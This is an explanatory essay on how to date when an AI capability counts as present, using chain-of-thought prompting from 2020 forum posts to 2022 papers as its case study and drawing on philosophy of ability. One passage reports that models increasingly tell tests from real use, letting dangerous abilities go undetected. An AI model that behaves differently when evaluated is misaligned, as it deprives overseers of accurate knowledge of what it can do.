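# When an AI capability counts as present: first demonstration, reliability threshold or public availability

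## The candidate dates and why the choice matters

An AI capability is a task that a system can perform, together with how well and under what conditions it performs the task. Writers on AI progress often attach a year to a capability. That year can be when a system was first recorded performing the task, when systems began to perform it dependably, when the public got access to such a system, or when a product began to do it without any special request. For some capabilities these events are years apart, and a claim that AI advanced suddenly can depend on which one the writer had in mind.

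Step-by-step reasoning has at least four dates in print. OpenAI published GPT-3, a program that continues whatever text a user gives it, in May 2020, according to Marginal Revolution's *gpt 3 etc* (2020). By July, according to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, early users had found that GPT-3 failed at most simple multiplication but could do it inside a fictional dialogue where a character worked through the problem in steps. Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did* gives January 2022 as the month when a Google team led by Jason Wei published the technique as "chain of thought". The magazine IEEE Spectrum dates a Google team's introduction of it to 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the prompting trick to 2022 and its automation to 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first of a line of models specially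 trained to write out the steps themselves.

The 2023 date is probably a slip, since the paper had been out for a year by then. The other three dates are each correct for a different event.

### The basic terms

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. It writes by predicting one fragment after another. The prompt is the text that the user or the surrounding software gives it, such as a question, an instruction or the opening of a story.

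The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of such a model into stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which only continues text. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour by training it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not (reinforcement learning). They then combine the model with other software to make a system. In the report's terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system consisting of several models with a chat window, web access and content filters.

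The software around a model is its scaffold. A scaffold may supply prompts, keep notes between steps, or run the model several times and pick the best result. In tool use, the model writes a request to a search engine, calculator or code interpreter, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result as new text. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare models.

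Chain of thought is the intermediate steps that a model writes out before its answer. Gwern gives a simple account of why it helps. GPT-3 has no working memory apart from the text already written, so an immediate answer to a long sum is close to a guess, whereas written steps give later predictions something to build on. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *P*, and one wrong step spoils the result, the final answer is correct with probability *P*ⁿ. Splitting a problem into smaller, easier steps raises *P*. Over five steps, raising *P* from 90% to 99% raises the chance of a correct answer from about 59% to about 95%.

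Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that having a model write out its steps plainly improves results, but that the text does not necessarily reflect what happens inside the model and that one can delete much of it without harm. We can therefore date the improvement in answers that comes with written steps, but whether those steps are the model's reasoning is a separate dispute.

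The steps can also come about in several ways. A user can ask for them. A programmer can build the request into the software, as in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), a study of grid puzzles whose software made the model fill in a "reasoning" field before the answer field. Or a developer can train the model, usually by reinforcement learning, to deliberate in a separate channel. The study distinguishes this last method from the other two. The distinction matters for dating a capability because the last method requires a new round of training, while the first requires only a user who thinks to ask.

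Elicitation is any method of drawing out an ability that a model already has. *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) divides these methods mainly into prompting, which changes the model's input, and fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, though researchers can use both together. With fine-tuning, it is harder to tell whether the training drew out an existing ability or added a new one. A latent capability is one that a model has but does not show in normal use. GPT-3's ability to multiply step by step was latent until somebody thought of the dialogue that drew it out.

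### Four dates, and a fifth inside the company

The first demonstration is the earliest recorded case of a system showing the ability, whether in a paper, a forum post or a demo. Historians use this date, as do people settling disputes over priority. It also matters to people who worry about dangerous abilities, because it is the earliest point at which an attentive outsider could have known. A single success is enough, even if the ability is unreliable. An early LessWrong post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, reports getting GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between two running copies. The run needed two retries, and GPT-3 struggled with large additions. A reader who pasted in a similar opening prompt got a muddled reply, and the poster responded that it was not a matter of "it works" or "it doesn't work".

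Under a reliability threshold, an ability counts as present from the day a system reaches a success rate fixed in advance on a stated set of tasks. This date suits a hospital, a bank or a software firm deciding whether to hand work over, since one success in ten tries is no use to them. The rate needs to be fixed in advance because anyone who chooses it afterwards can get nearly any date they like. In the five-step example, a system with 90% success per step would count as having the ability at a threshold of 50% but not at 80%.

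This date depends on the test conditions as much as on the rate. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, with a simple scaffold. It scored 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the same model, which had more computation available and prompts suited to the benchmark. With a 50% threshold, the same model would count as having the ability with the second scaffold but not the first. A reliability date is therefore of little use without a description of the scaffold.

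Public availability is the date when people outside the developing company could first use the ability without special permission. Economists studying effects on jobs need this date, as do teachers, the police and anyone else who has to deal with what ordinary people can now do. It can come before the first demonstration, because a company can release a model with an ability that nobody has noticed yet.

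Default behaviour is what a product does when the user asks for nothing special. Most users never learn prompting tricks, so an ability reaches them in practice when it becomes the default. That is the date to use when explaining why the public suddenly found a chatbot better. Sources can still differ on it by a year or more. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) notes that developers have trained some models, through human feedback, to write out their reasoning without instruction. Gwern describes training on step-by-step text as standard by 2023, a year before o1. A model that often shows its working on a maths question and a model that deliberates at length before every hard answer both have chain of thought "by default", so a careful writer would say which is meant.

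Another candidate is the date of internal availability, when a developer's own staff could first use a model with the ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies deploy systems for their own use as well as for customers, and that outsiders know little about the internal ones. They mention an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at the level of a human gold medallist in 2025, an ability the public could read about but not use. Regulators have reason to ask for this date, as does anyone who suspects that a company's private models are speeding up its research.

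### The missing-ingredient argument

Much of the interest in these dates comes from an argument about how future AI will become useful. An ingredient, here, is an ability or technique that people say more general AI needs, such as chain of thought, tool use or long-term memory. The argument is that useful work usually takes several complementary skills, so strength in one does little good while another is missing, just as an engine won't run without a fuel pump. AI may therefore become very good at most of what a job requires and still be of little use for it. When developers supply the last ingredient, AI suddenly becomes much more useful, even if that ingredient is a small advance on its own.

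Improving a weak skill matters much more when skills are complementary. Suppose ten skills are each scored from 0 to 1, with nine at 0.9 and one at 0.1. If usefulness is the average of the scores, raising the weak skill to 0.9 increases usefulness only from 0.82 to 0.9. If the skills are complementary, so that usefulness is the product of the scores, the same improvement increases it about ninefold, from about 0.04 to 0.35.

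*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the argument mainly by comparison with human evolution. Human brains resemble chimpanzee brains but are three or four times larger. They grew in small steps, yet only humans went to the moon. The page suggests that several factors may each have had to be good enough before they worked together, and that AI might show an important jump in practical ability "once the last piece clicks into place". It lists good long-term memory and the ability to keep learning as possible missing pieces, and says there could be a dozen others.

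AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets out two related arguments for sudden jumps in progress, though the organisation does not find them convincing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) In the first, a machine can replace a person at a task only once it is adequate at every part of the task, and by then it will be far better than a person at some parts. For example, self-driving cars that are safe enough for every road might be vastly better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they arrive. In the second, steady improvement brings a sudden payoff when it crosses a threshold. Boats may improve smoothly, but at some point one of them can reach the next island.

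If supplying a missing skill makes AI's usefulness jump, some of the skills AI has already gained should have produced jumps, which gives us a way to test the idea. AI Impacts measures the size of a jump by how many years progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. By that measure, computer chess jumped by a bit over five years in 2007.

But the test depends on when the ingredient arrived. Suppose some measure of usefulness had climbed steeply at the end of 2024 and at no other time. An analyst who dates step-by-step reasoning by o1 would see a jump when the argument predicts one. Another analyst, looking at the same curve but dating the ingredient by the users of July 2020, would see that it had been present for four years before usefulness climbed steeply.

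First demonstrations create another problem. When a count goes from zero to one, the earlier rate of progress was zero, so the jump equals infinitely many years of progress at that rate. AI Impacts excludes such cases, giving the example of a particular brand of scooter on its first day of production. The number of systems known to have an ability always goes from zero to one at the first demonstration, so every ability would look abrupt by that measure.

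### Abilities older than their first demonstration

Latent capability makes all five dates less secure. A first demonstration proves that the ability existed by that day, but not how long it had existed. Setting an earliest possible date would require showing that no system had the ability before then, and the usual evidence for that is a record of failed attempts. But as Gwern writes, "sampling can show the presence of knowledge but not the absence", and a failed attempt may only mean that the tester used the wrong prompt.

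GPT-3 is the standard example. Its developers' paper reported that it mostly failed at arithmetic problems like multiplication. That was accurate for questions put directly, but within about two months it was out of date as a description of what the model could do, even though nobody had retrained it. Gwern suggests that the ability had not appeared earlier because people rarely write out their working in the kind of text GPT-3 learned to imitate, so the model went straight to an answer unless a prompt steered it to work through the problem.

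Gwern treats step-by-step solving as new in GPT-3, not something GPT-2 could already do when it came out in February 2019, because smaller models make too many errors at each step for the method to help. This explanation is better evidence than failed prompts alone because it gives a reason for the failures, but it is still a conjecture about how the method works.

How long the ability stayed hidden depends on which demonstration one counts. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, measures from the GPT-3 paper to Google's chain-of-thought paper and gets 19 months. He concludes that it may be impossible to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before its release. The delay is only about two months if one measures to when users discovered the ability. His conclusion still holds, because users also made their discovery after release, but for most of the 19 months the ability was openly visible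 on forums while much of the research world didn't know about it.

The other dates have problems too. A reliability date will be too late if the testers elicited the model badly. An ability can be available, internally or publicly, before anyone realises it, so historians may have to move those dates back once somebody finds the right prompt for an old model. The date when a product starts using an ability by default is easier to observe, but it doesn't show how long the ability had already existed. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could let dangerous abilities go undetected. An ability that nobody has drawn out yet has no first demonstration, so it is missing from any list of dated ingredients.

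## What it means to have a capability: philosophical accounts

To say when an ability first appeared, one has to decide what counts as having it. Philosophers have long argued about this question for human abilities. In 1975, Anthony Kenny gave the example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye by fluke once in a lifetime and can't repeat it (the example appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities*, 2010). Kenny held that this player does not have the ability to hit the bullseye. If he was right, a first demonstration does not by itself show that an ability is present.

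### One success or many

Kenny also gave the example of someone drawing from a pack of cards without seeing their faces. This person can draw a card that is red or black on request, but can't draw a red one on request, or a black one. Possibility works differently, because if it is possible that A or B happens, then either A is possible or B is. Kenny concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility.

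Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, extends the point with a bad darts player who always hits the board. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the player is certain to hit one of them. If hitting a region proved the ability to hit it, there would have to be some particular tiny region that this bad player is able to hit, which is not credible.

In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) disagrees with Kenny. His example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. People asked for the chance that Susie will be able to hit it at 3 pm tend to answer 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since she has no control. His evidence isn't strong, since it consists of his own intuitions and some informal polling. But his claim is also narrower than it sounds, because it concerns only what Susie can do on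 one particular throw.

Philosophers distinguish the specific ability to do something on a particular occasion from the general ability to do it. In the encyclopedia's example, a trained tennis player who is miles from a court with no racket has the general ability to serve but not the specific one. Mandelkern grants that one success does not establish a general ability. Claims about AI capabilities are nearly always general. "GPT-3 can multiply", for example, is a claim about multiplication problems, not about a single run. So even on his view, a screenshot of one correct product shows only that the model could do that multiplication on that occasion.

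Boylan also notices that tense matters. Once the dart has hit the bullseye, "I was able to hit the bullseye on that throw" is hard to deny, even though "I can hit it" would have been unwarranted a moment earlier. Historians of AI always write after the result is known, so they can easily say "the model was able to do this in 2020." That may be true of the run somebody posted but false of the model in general.

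The opposite mistake is to dismiss a success because nobody expected it. Kirley (2022) points out that a success can be surprising without being a fluke. First demonstrations are usually surprising, which is why people post them. Repeating the run is a better way to tell whether a success was a fluke than considering how surprised people were.

### Three conditions on a capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to apply this philosophy to language models. Harding and Sharadin set three conditions that any account should meet, and illustrate them with the example of a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

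**Reliability.** One correct verdict on one vase shows little, because Kevin may have guessed. For models, Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (the word-fragments that language models read and write) at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could produce any answer a language model has ever produced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ tries, but a one-token answer such as "57" about once in 50,000. A user who ran it many times and kept only the successes could post a screenshot of UNIFORM correctly adding 23 and 34. Harding and Sharadin think UNIFORM has almost no abilities.

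Technical work often builds the same condition into its definitions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), for example, requires a minimum probability of success to exclude lucky guesses. The right minimum depends on the ability. Harding and Sharadin note that a single situation in which a model does something harmful, such as producing hate speech, may be cause for concern. It can therefore be reasonable to count a dangerous ability as present earlier than a useful one that is equally unreliable.

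**Competence versus performance.** The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does with it on a given occasion. Someone skilled at judging vases keeps that skill even when the light is too dim to use it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A base model may similarly be unable to answer in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one.

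Some failures come from how a model receives text more than from how it thinks. A model may receive the word "strawberry" as three chunks, "str", "aw" and "berry", without direct access to the letters. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) compares the resulting mistakes to a limitation of perception. An account of capability has to allow for abilities that persist despite such failures. Experiments on hidden abilities also depend on this distinction between lacking an ability and failing to show it.

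**Non-coincidence.** Even reliable success may not show that a capability is present. Kevin may have seen all the test vases before and memorised the labels, or he may be sorting them by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin give similar examples from AI. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset of causes and effects that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

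This condition matters for dating a capability. If a benchmark's questions were in the training data, a high score shows when the model learned the answers, even though it looks like good evidence that the ability has arrived.

### From "some conditions" to "trying"

Harding and Sharadin use the name "orthodox analysis" for the view of capability that they think people who build and test models mostly work with. On this view, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions under which it reliably does X. Background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each output token, and the software that converts text into tokens and back. The analysis requires success across many questions, and it allows that a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another. But it does not rule out coincidental success, since a model that has memorised the test also succeeds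 reliably.

Their own proposal borrows from an old idea about human ability, with a precursor in David Hume, that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. They propose that a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it "tries" to. A model "tries" to do X when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at doing X. They say their account doesn't depend on whether this deserves to be called trying.

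One proposed practical test of whether a model has a capability is to vary the input. The output should change when the tester changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not.

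Suppose the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question. The model again gives the right answer, but it will also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it is following the instruction and not adding. Or suppose the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to write 57. Replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" may produce a different number, although the sum hasn't changed. In both cases something other than addition explains the answer better.

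A full evaluation along these lines would put many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task, and calculate the success rate among the rest. Discarding outputs can change the date from which a model counts as having an ability. Suppose a model attempts 40 sums out of 100 and gets 38 right. Its success rate is 95% of attempts but only 38% of all questions, so it meets an 80% threshold only if the non-attempts are discarded. Harding and Sharadin are wary of ability claims about models that attempt only a narrow range of questions, but they set no minimum range.

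The test has other limits, most of which they acknowledge. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task. It can also be unclear how much a question must be reworded to go beyond what the model has memorised. And no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that produce the same outputs under all conditions, so testers may sometimes need to look inside the model.

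Defining ability by trying also faces an old objection. Keith Lehrer described someone so averse to red sweets that they can't bring themselves to choose one. They would take one if they chose to, yet they are unable to take one. A model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech would be a similar case. We would want to say that it had lost the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. Harding and Sharadin offer an optional amendment, which requires that the model have some action practically available to it that would normally lead to X if it tried that action. Without something like this, their account can be used to date when an ability began, but not easily when it ended.

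### The dates that follow

Whether GPT-3 could multiply in May 2020 depends on the account of capability. If one fixed test with one fixed prompt settles the matter, it could not, because it mostly failed when asked directly. On the orthodox analysis, it had the ability from the end of its training, provided that its later step-by-step successes were reliable enough. The prompt that produced them would already have worked, even if nobody had found it yet. On this view, people only learned of the ability in July 2020.

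Harding and Sharadin's analysis gives the same early date if GPT-3's answers depended on the numbers it was given. It would rule out a date based on memorised answers.

Failed prompts don't rule out that a better one would have worked, so revisions to this kind of date for a capability mostly move it earlier. The date moves later only when someone finds that a celebrated success was luck or was copied from the training data.

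Fixing the conditions in which people use the model gives a later date. Harding and Sharadin call what a model can do under those conditions a deployment-specific ability. In a typical chatbot the company fixes everything except the prompt, so the model has an ability there if some prompt a user could write would produce it. In a customer-service program that offers only a menu of set questions, the user can't vary even the prompt, so the model may have a skill it can't use, like the tennis player with no racket. By this standard, GPT-3 could multiply step by step from 2020 where users typed freely, but in a program with a menu it could do so only once the operator added a suitable prompt.

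A content filter is another example. If a filter blocked every harmful output of a certain kind, the model would keep the general ability to produce such outputs, but the product that combines the model and the filter would lack it. Removing the filter would give the product the ability without changing the model, and an observer who saw only the product would record a sudden advance.

Default behaviour also requires a distinction between what a model can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) call these tendencies propensities in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. More of a capability always helps with a task, but a propensity such as caution can do harm if it is too strong or too weak. They predicted models' behaviour better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone. A product that starts showing its working without being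 asked may have gained only a propensity, although the extra written steps will also raise its scores.

Harding and Sharadin identify a model by its architecture and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so any fine-tuning produces a new model. By that convention, OpenAI's o1 is a different model from any earlier one, and the date it first showed an ability can't serve as a second date for an earlier model's ability. They accept, however, that if very little tuning brings out an ability, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had it.

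### Can the prompt supply the ability?

The obvious objection to "some conditions" is that it is too permissive, because a long enough prompt or an elaborate enough scaffold could do the task itself, and the capability would be wrongly attributed to the model.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) makes this worry precise by proving that a single fixed transformer (the type of network behind most language models) can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The prompt contains a program made of simple instructions for two tapes of zeros and ones: move left or right, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what is on the tape, or halt. The transformer carries these out one at a time and keeps track by writing down its steps. The proof uses a transformer that Qiu and colleagues designed for the purpose, with exact arithmetic, so it does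 not show that any commercial model could do this in practice.

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) used an automated search to find a prompt under which a version of Meta's Llama 4 correctly carries out all 1,857 rules of a system that can simulate any computer. They then did the same with untrained networks that had random parameters. For these they trained a codebook, a pair of small networks that translate symbols into the untrained network's inputs and its outputs back into symbols.

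This is awkward for the orthodox analysis. If the codebook counts as a background condition, an untrained network can already do everything a computer can do, and every AI ability dates from the first time someone built a big enough network, which makes the date useless. Defenders of the analysis can't easily rule the codebook out, because Harding and Sharadin themselves treat the software that converts text to tokens as background.

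The requirement that the model "try" excludes prompts that contain the answer, like the order to output 57, but not prompts that contain the method. If a prompt sets out a complete program for addition and the model follows it, the answer will change when the tester replaces 23 with 24 and stay the same when the tester rewords the question around the program. The model passes the test, although whoever wrote the prompt supplied the knowledge of how to add.

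Their rule about where a model ends and its surroundings begin, which they call the fixed-point perspective, helps more. It makes sense to treat a feature of the scaffold as part of the model to the extent that testers hold that feature fixed across all evaluations of the model. They add that when a scaffold becomes especially complex, for instance by chaining many calls to a model together, it is appropriate to regard the whole as a new model. The untrained network with its codebook would then be a new system, and its abilities would date from when the codebook was trained. Likewise, the abilities of a language model with a long program permanently in its prompt would date from when someone wrote the program.

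This approach is sensible, but it leaves much undecided. Harding and Sharadin describe the choice of boundary as largely conventional, and they give no measure of when a scaffold is complex enough to make a new model. Two laboratories that hold different things fixed will draw different boundaries around the same software and may date its capabilities differently. The boundary can also move over time. If testers vary a search tool one year and leave it always on the next, the tool becomes part of the system instead of background, even if no engineer has changed it.

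It may be better to treat capability as a matter of degree than to look for a sharp boundary. Lewandowski and colleagues argue that what training improves is "programmability", the ease of finding a prompt that produces the desired behaviour. Harding and Sharadin suggest in passing that the amount of fine-tuning needed to bring out an ability could measure how hard it is to elicit. On this approach, one would ask how much the user had to contribute. A short dialogue in which a character works through a sum contributes little, while a page of instructions for long multiplication contributes a lot. The cut-off would still be a choice, but people could see it and argue about it.

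Evaluators can record what they held fixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, adopt Harding and Sharadin's division for this purpose. They list the system's version and architecture under its identity, and its tools, settings and computing budget under the context of the test. With this record, a later reader can at least tell whether two dates refer to the same system tested in the same context.

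### Oxygen, and finding something before understanding it

The question of when a model has an ability is separate from the question of when people discovered it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that questions about when something was discovered may have no exact answer. His main example is the discovery of oxygen, which he discusses in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962).

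The Swedish apothecary Carl Scheele was the first to prepare a fairly pure sample of oxygen, but he published only after others had announced the discovery. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide. In 1775 he decided it was ordinary air with less than the usual amount of phlogiston, a substance chemists then thought burning things released. In early 1775 Antoine Lavoisier also thought the gas was air, only purer. By 1777 he had concluded that it was a distinct gas and one of the two main constituents of the atmosphere, but he still wrongly believed that it contained a "principle of acidity" combined with the matter of heat.

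Kuhn concludes that chemists had not discovered oxygen before 1774, that they had discovered it by 1777 or shortly afterwards, and that any exact date in between is arbitrary. Discovering a new sort of thing takes time because it involves recognising "both that something is and what it is".

Priestley and Lavoisier both used a standard test of air quality. They mixed two volumes of the gas with one of nitric oxide and measured what was left. Oxygen left about as much as ordinary air did, so they took it for air. Much later, and partly by accident, Priestley tried four times as much nitric oxide and found that almost nothing remained. The people who designed the test had not expected a gas like oxygen. Asking GPT-3 to multiply numbers without room for intermediate steps is a close parallel. It was also a standard test, and it missed an ability that a different procedure brought out.

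GPT-3's users in July 2020 had one advantage over Priestley, who isolated oxygen but misdescribed it. They could see that the model did better when it worked through a problem in steps, and they already knew what working in steps was. Kuhn allows that when the concepts are ready in advance, people can discover at once that a thing exists and what it is. July 2020 is therefore a fairly sharp date for the discovery of the bare fact that written steps improve GPT-3's answers. The name "chain of thought", introduced in January 2022, added less to that discovery than Lavoisier's theory added to the discovery of oxygen.

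Kuhn's argument is stronger when applied to the claim that the model was *reasoning*. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that researchers need a surrounding theory of a capability before they can say that a test measures it. Whether the written steps reflect what happens inside the model is still in dispute, so by Kuhn's standard people may have found the effect in 2020 but not yet finished discovering what it is.

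A model's ability also differs from oxygen in that oxygen existed long before there were chemists, whereas GPT-3 did not exist until OpenAI trained it. A historian can therefore look for the date when a model's ability began without settling who discovered what.

Kuhn leaves Scheele out of the story because Scheele published too late to affect it. That reason doesn't rule out the GPT-3 users, who posted their results openly at the time. It has yet to be established whether the researchers who later named the technique had read those results.

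## Chain of thought, from forum posts to product default

The Google team that named chain of thought in 2022 could have gotten the idea from earlier research, without seeing the forum posts. Other researchers had been training models on worked solutions for years, and the team's paper cites them.

### Training on worked solutions

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Wang Ling and colleagues gathered about 100,000 algebra questions, each with five possible answers and an English explanation of how to reach the right one. They trained a network to write an explanation before choosing an answer. It chose correctly 36.4% of the time, while a standard network trained on the same data got about 21%, hardly better than guessing.

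One could use this paper to date step-by-step solving to 2017, although Ling and colleagues built their network for one kind of problem and trained it on explanations of such problems. In July 2020, by contrast, people found that a general-purpose model, trained only to continue text, would work through a problem in steps if somebody set up the right conversation.

### The players and the forum posts

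AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which the player types what a character says or does and a language model continues the story. The blog post *GPT-3* (2020), dated 23 July, explains that OpenAI was still testing its own GPT-3 service with a closed group, but that anyone could try a version of the model in the game. The blogger asked it questions in the style of a Turing test and was not very impressed at first. The game turned out to run by default on a mixture of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and players had to switch to a paid setting called Dragon to get the stronger model. A discussion thread from that August, *The holy founding text of The Church of the Next Word* (2020), gives the price as $10 a month, with a free one-week trial.

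Some of these players posted on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and The Atlantic told their story in April 2026. According to Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of the article, they asked a character in the game to solve a maths problem and explain it step by step. The character reached the right answer and stayed in role while explaining it. One poster thought this made sense, because a model based on human language would need people to talk to it as they would to a person.

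Gwern credits both the players and early users of OpenAI's own service with the discovery, and recalls that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed it widely. Some users found their own variants. Gwern's *‘GPT non-fiction’ directory* lists a 2020 post by a user called blixt, who had GPT-3 add an "internal monologue" in parentheses and found that it helped.

Posts like these can establish a first demonstration but not reliability, because players could regenerate replies they disliked and post only the best one.

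The LessWrong post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* is more useful because its author, whom Lara Translate identifies as Zach Robertson, left many of the mistakes in. Robertson began by asking GPT-3 how to add up a list of numbers. Some of its suggestions made no sense, and he steered it towards one that worked. One copy of GPT-3 read off the first number in the list and returned the rest, while a second copy kept the total. For the list 9, 3, 4, 5, the running totals were 9, 12, 16 and 21, all correct.

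Earlier attempts had gone less well. The second copy gave 5 for 0 plus 4 until Robertson corrected it. It gave 483 for 455 plus 38, the answer you get if you forget to carry. After Robertson explained carrying, it got two sums right, then gave 1241 for 115 plus 23.

So the post documents a person and a model solving a problem together, with the person making most of the decisions about how to split it up. This is further from chain of thought than the players' trick, in which the character produced the steps. A commenter predicted that the GPT-3 examples to spread furthest would be those where it was hardest to see how much work the human had done, but thought this was only a small part of Robertson's result. Robertson called the idea unoriginal and claimed only to know of no earlier implementation.

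Two commenters had trouble reproducing results like these in AI Dungeon, and one suspected that the game used a weaker version of GPT-3. The suspicion had some basis, because the company behind the game had trained Dragon, its GPT-3 model, further on adventure stories, and GPT-2 wrote the first reply to any custom opening, even for paying players. Someone who pasted in a question and gave up after one muddled reply may not have tested GPT-3 at all.

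### Why 2022 is the wrong year

Several retellings date the players' discovery to 2022. Of these, AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* dates Google's to 2023, and Nolan's *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did* dates Google's paper to January 2024.

The correct dates are July 2020 and January 2022. Gwern and Lara Translate both date the discovery to July 2020, and other documents from the time fit that date. The blog post of 23 July shows that outsiders could already use GPT-3 through the game. Lara Translate reports that Robertson presented the step-by-step idea in September 2020. Robertson's slides, *GPT3* (2020), list abilities that people were then reporting, such as programming a website and almost passing a phone interview for a coding job.

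Nolan dates both events about two years late, which leaves the gap between them roughly right but seriously distorts the history of the ability. By 2022 several research groups had published on written reasoning steps, so players who found the trick then might not have been the first. Nolan's dates also imply that the ability went unnoticed for around two years after GPT-3's publication, when in fact users found it within about two months.

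### What the papers added

Gwern lists EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, as the first to rediscover the technique, followed by several academic teams. In February 2021 Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, which recommended prompts that get a model to reason before answering, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps."

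In October 2021, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, by Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that became a standard test for this kind of work. The team fine-tuned a small version of GPT-3 to write out full solutions, and it solved 20.6% of the problems. When they fine-tuned the same model to give only the final answer, it solved 5.2%. The players had already reported that writing out steps helped, and this controlled comparison gave an estimate of how much it helped a model trained to do so.

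In November 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues published *Show Your Work*, in which models wrote intermediate results in a "scratchpad" before giving an answer. The tasks included adding long numbers, evaluating polynomials and predicting the output of short computer programs. On polynomials, a model fine-tuned to use a scratchpad was right 50.7% of the time, against 31.8% for one fine-tuned to answer directly. With a few worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning, scores were lower, but the scratchpad still raised them from 8.8% to 20.1%.

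That second experiment is close to chain-of-thought prompting, and it came out two months before the paper usually credited with introducing the technique. But its tasks were narrower, and each had a fixed procedure that the examples spelled out.

Jason Wei and colleagues used ordinary English and a much wider range of problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022). For maths, they put eight solved problems in the prompt, each with its steps written out, and then added a new problem. They compared this with prompts whose examples gave only the answers. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of GSM8K with the answer-only examples and 56.9% with the steps. The model was the same, so the prompt must account for the difference.

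Wei and colleagues tested two other explanations. The model might have done better simply because it produced more text before answering, so they had it write a row of dots in place of the steps. The examples with steps might instead have helped it retrieve relevant facts, so they moved the steps to after the answer. Neither version did much better than ordinary prompting, which meant the steps had to have content and come before the answer.

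Google announced PaLM in April 2022, and Wei and colleagues added its well-known results in a revised version of their paper. The first version, from January, relied on older models such as LaMDA, which improved only from 6.5% to 14.3% on GSM8K with written steps. Dating the PaLM result by the paper's first appearance therefore puts it about three months too early. The difference matters because the two sets of results support different claims. LaMDA's scores show that written steps help, while PaLM's show that a model using them could solve more than half of a set of school maths problems.

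The gain also depended on model size. Wei and colleagues found little or no benefit below roughly 100 billion parameters, because smaller models wrote steps that read well but made no sense. Gwern estimates the threshold at about 80 billion. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, which supports Gwern's view that the ability was new in GPT-3.

Nye's and Wei's methods required someone to write worked examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (May 2022), Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with a single sentence, "Let's think step by step." This raised the score of one of OpenAI's models from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of problems.

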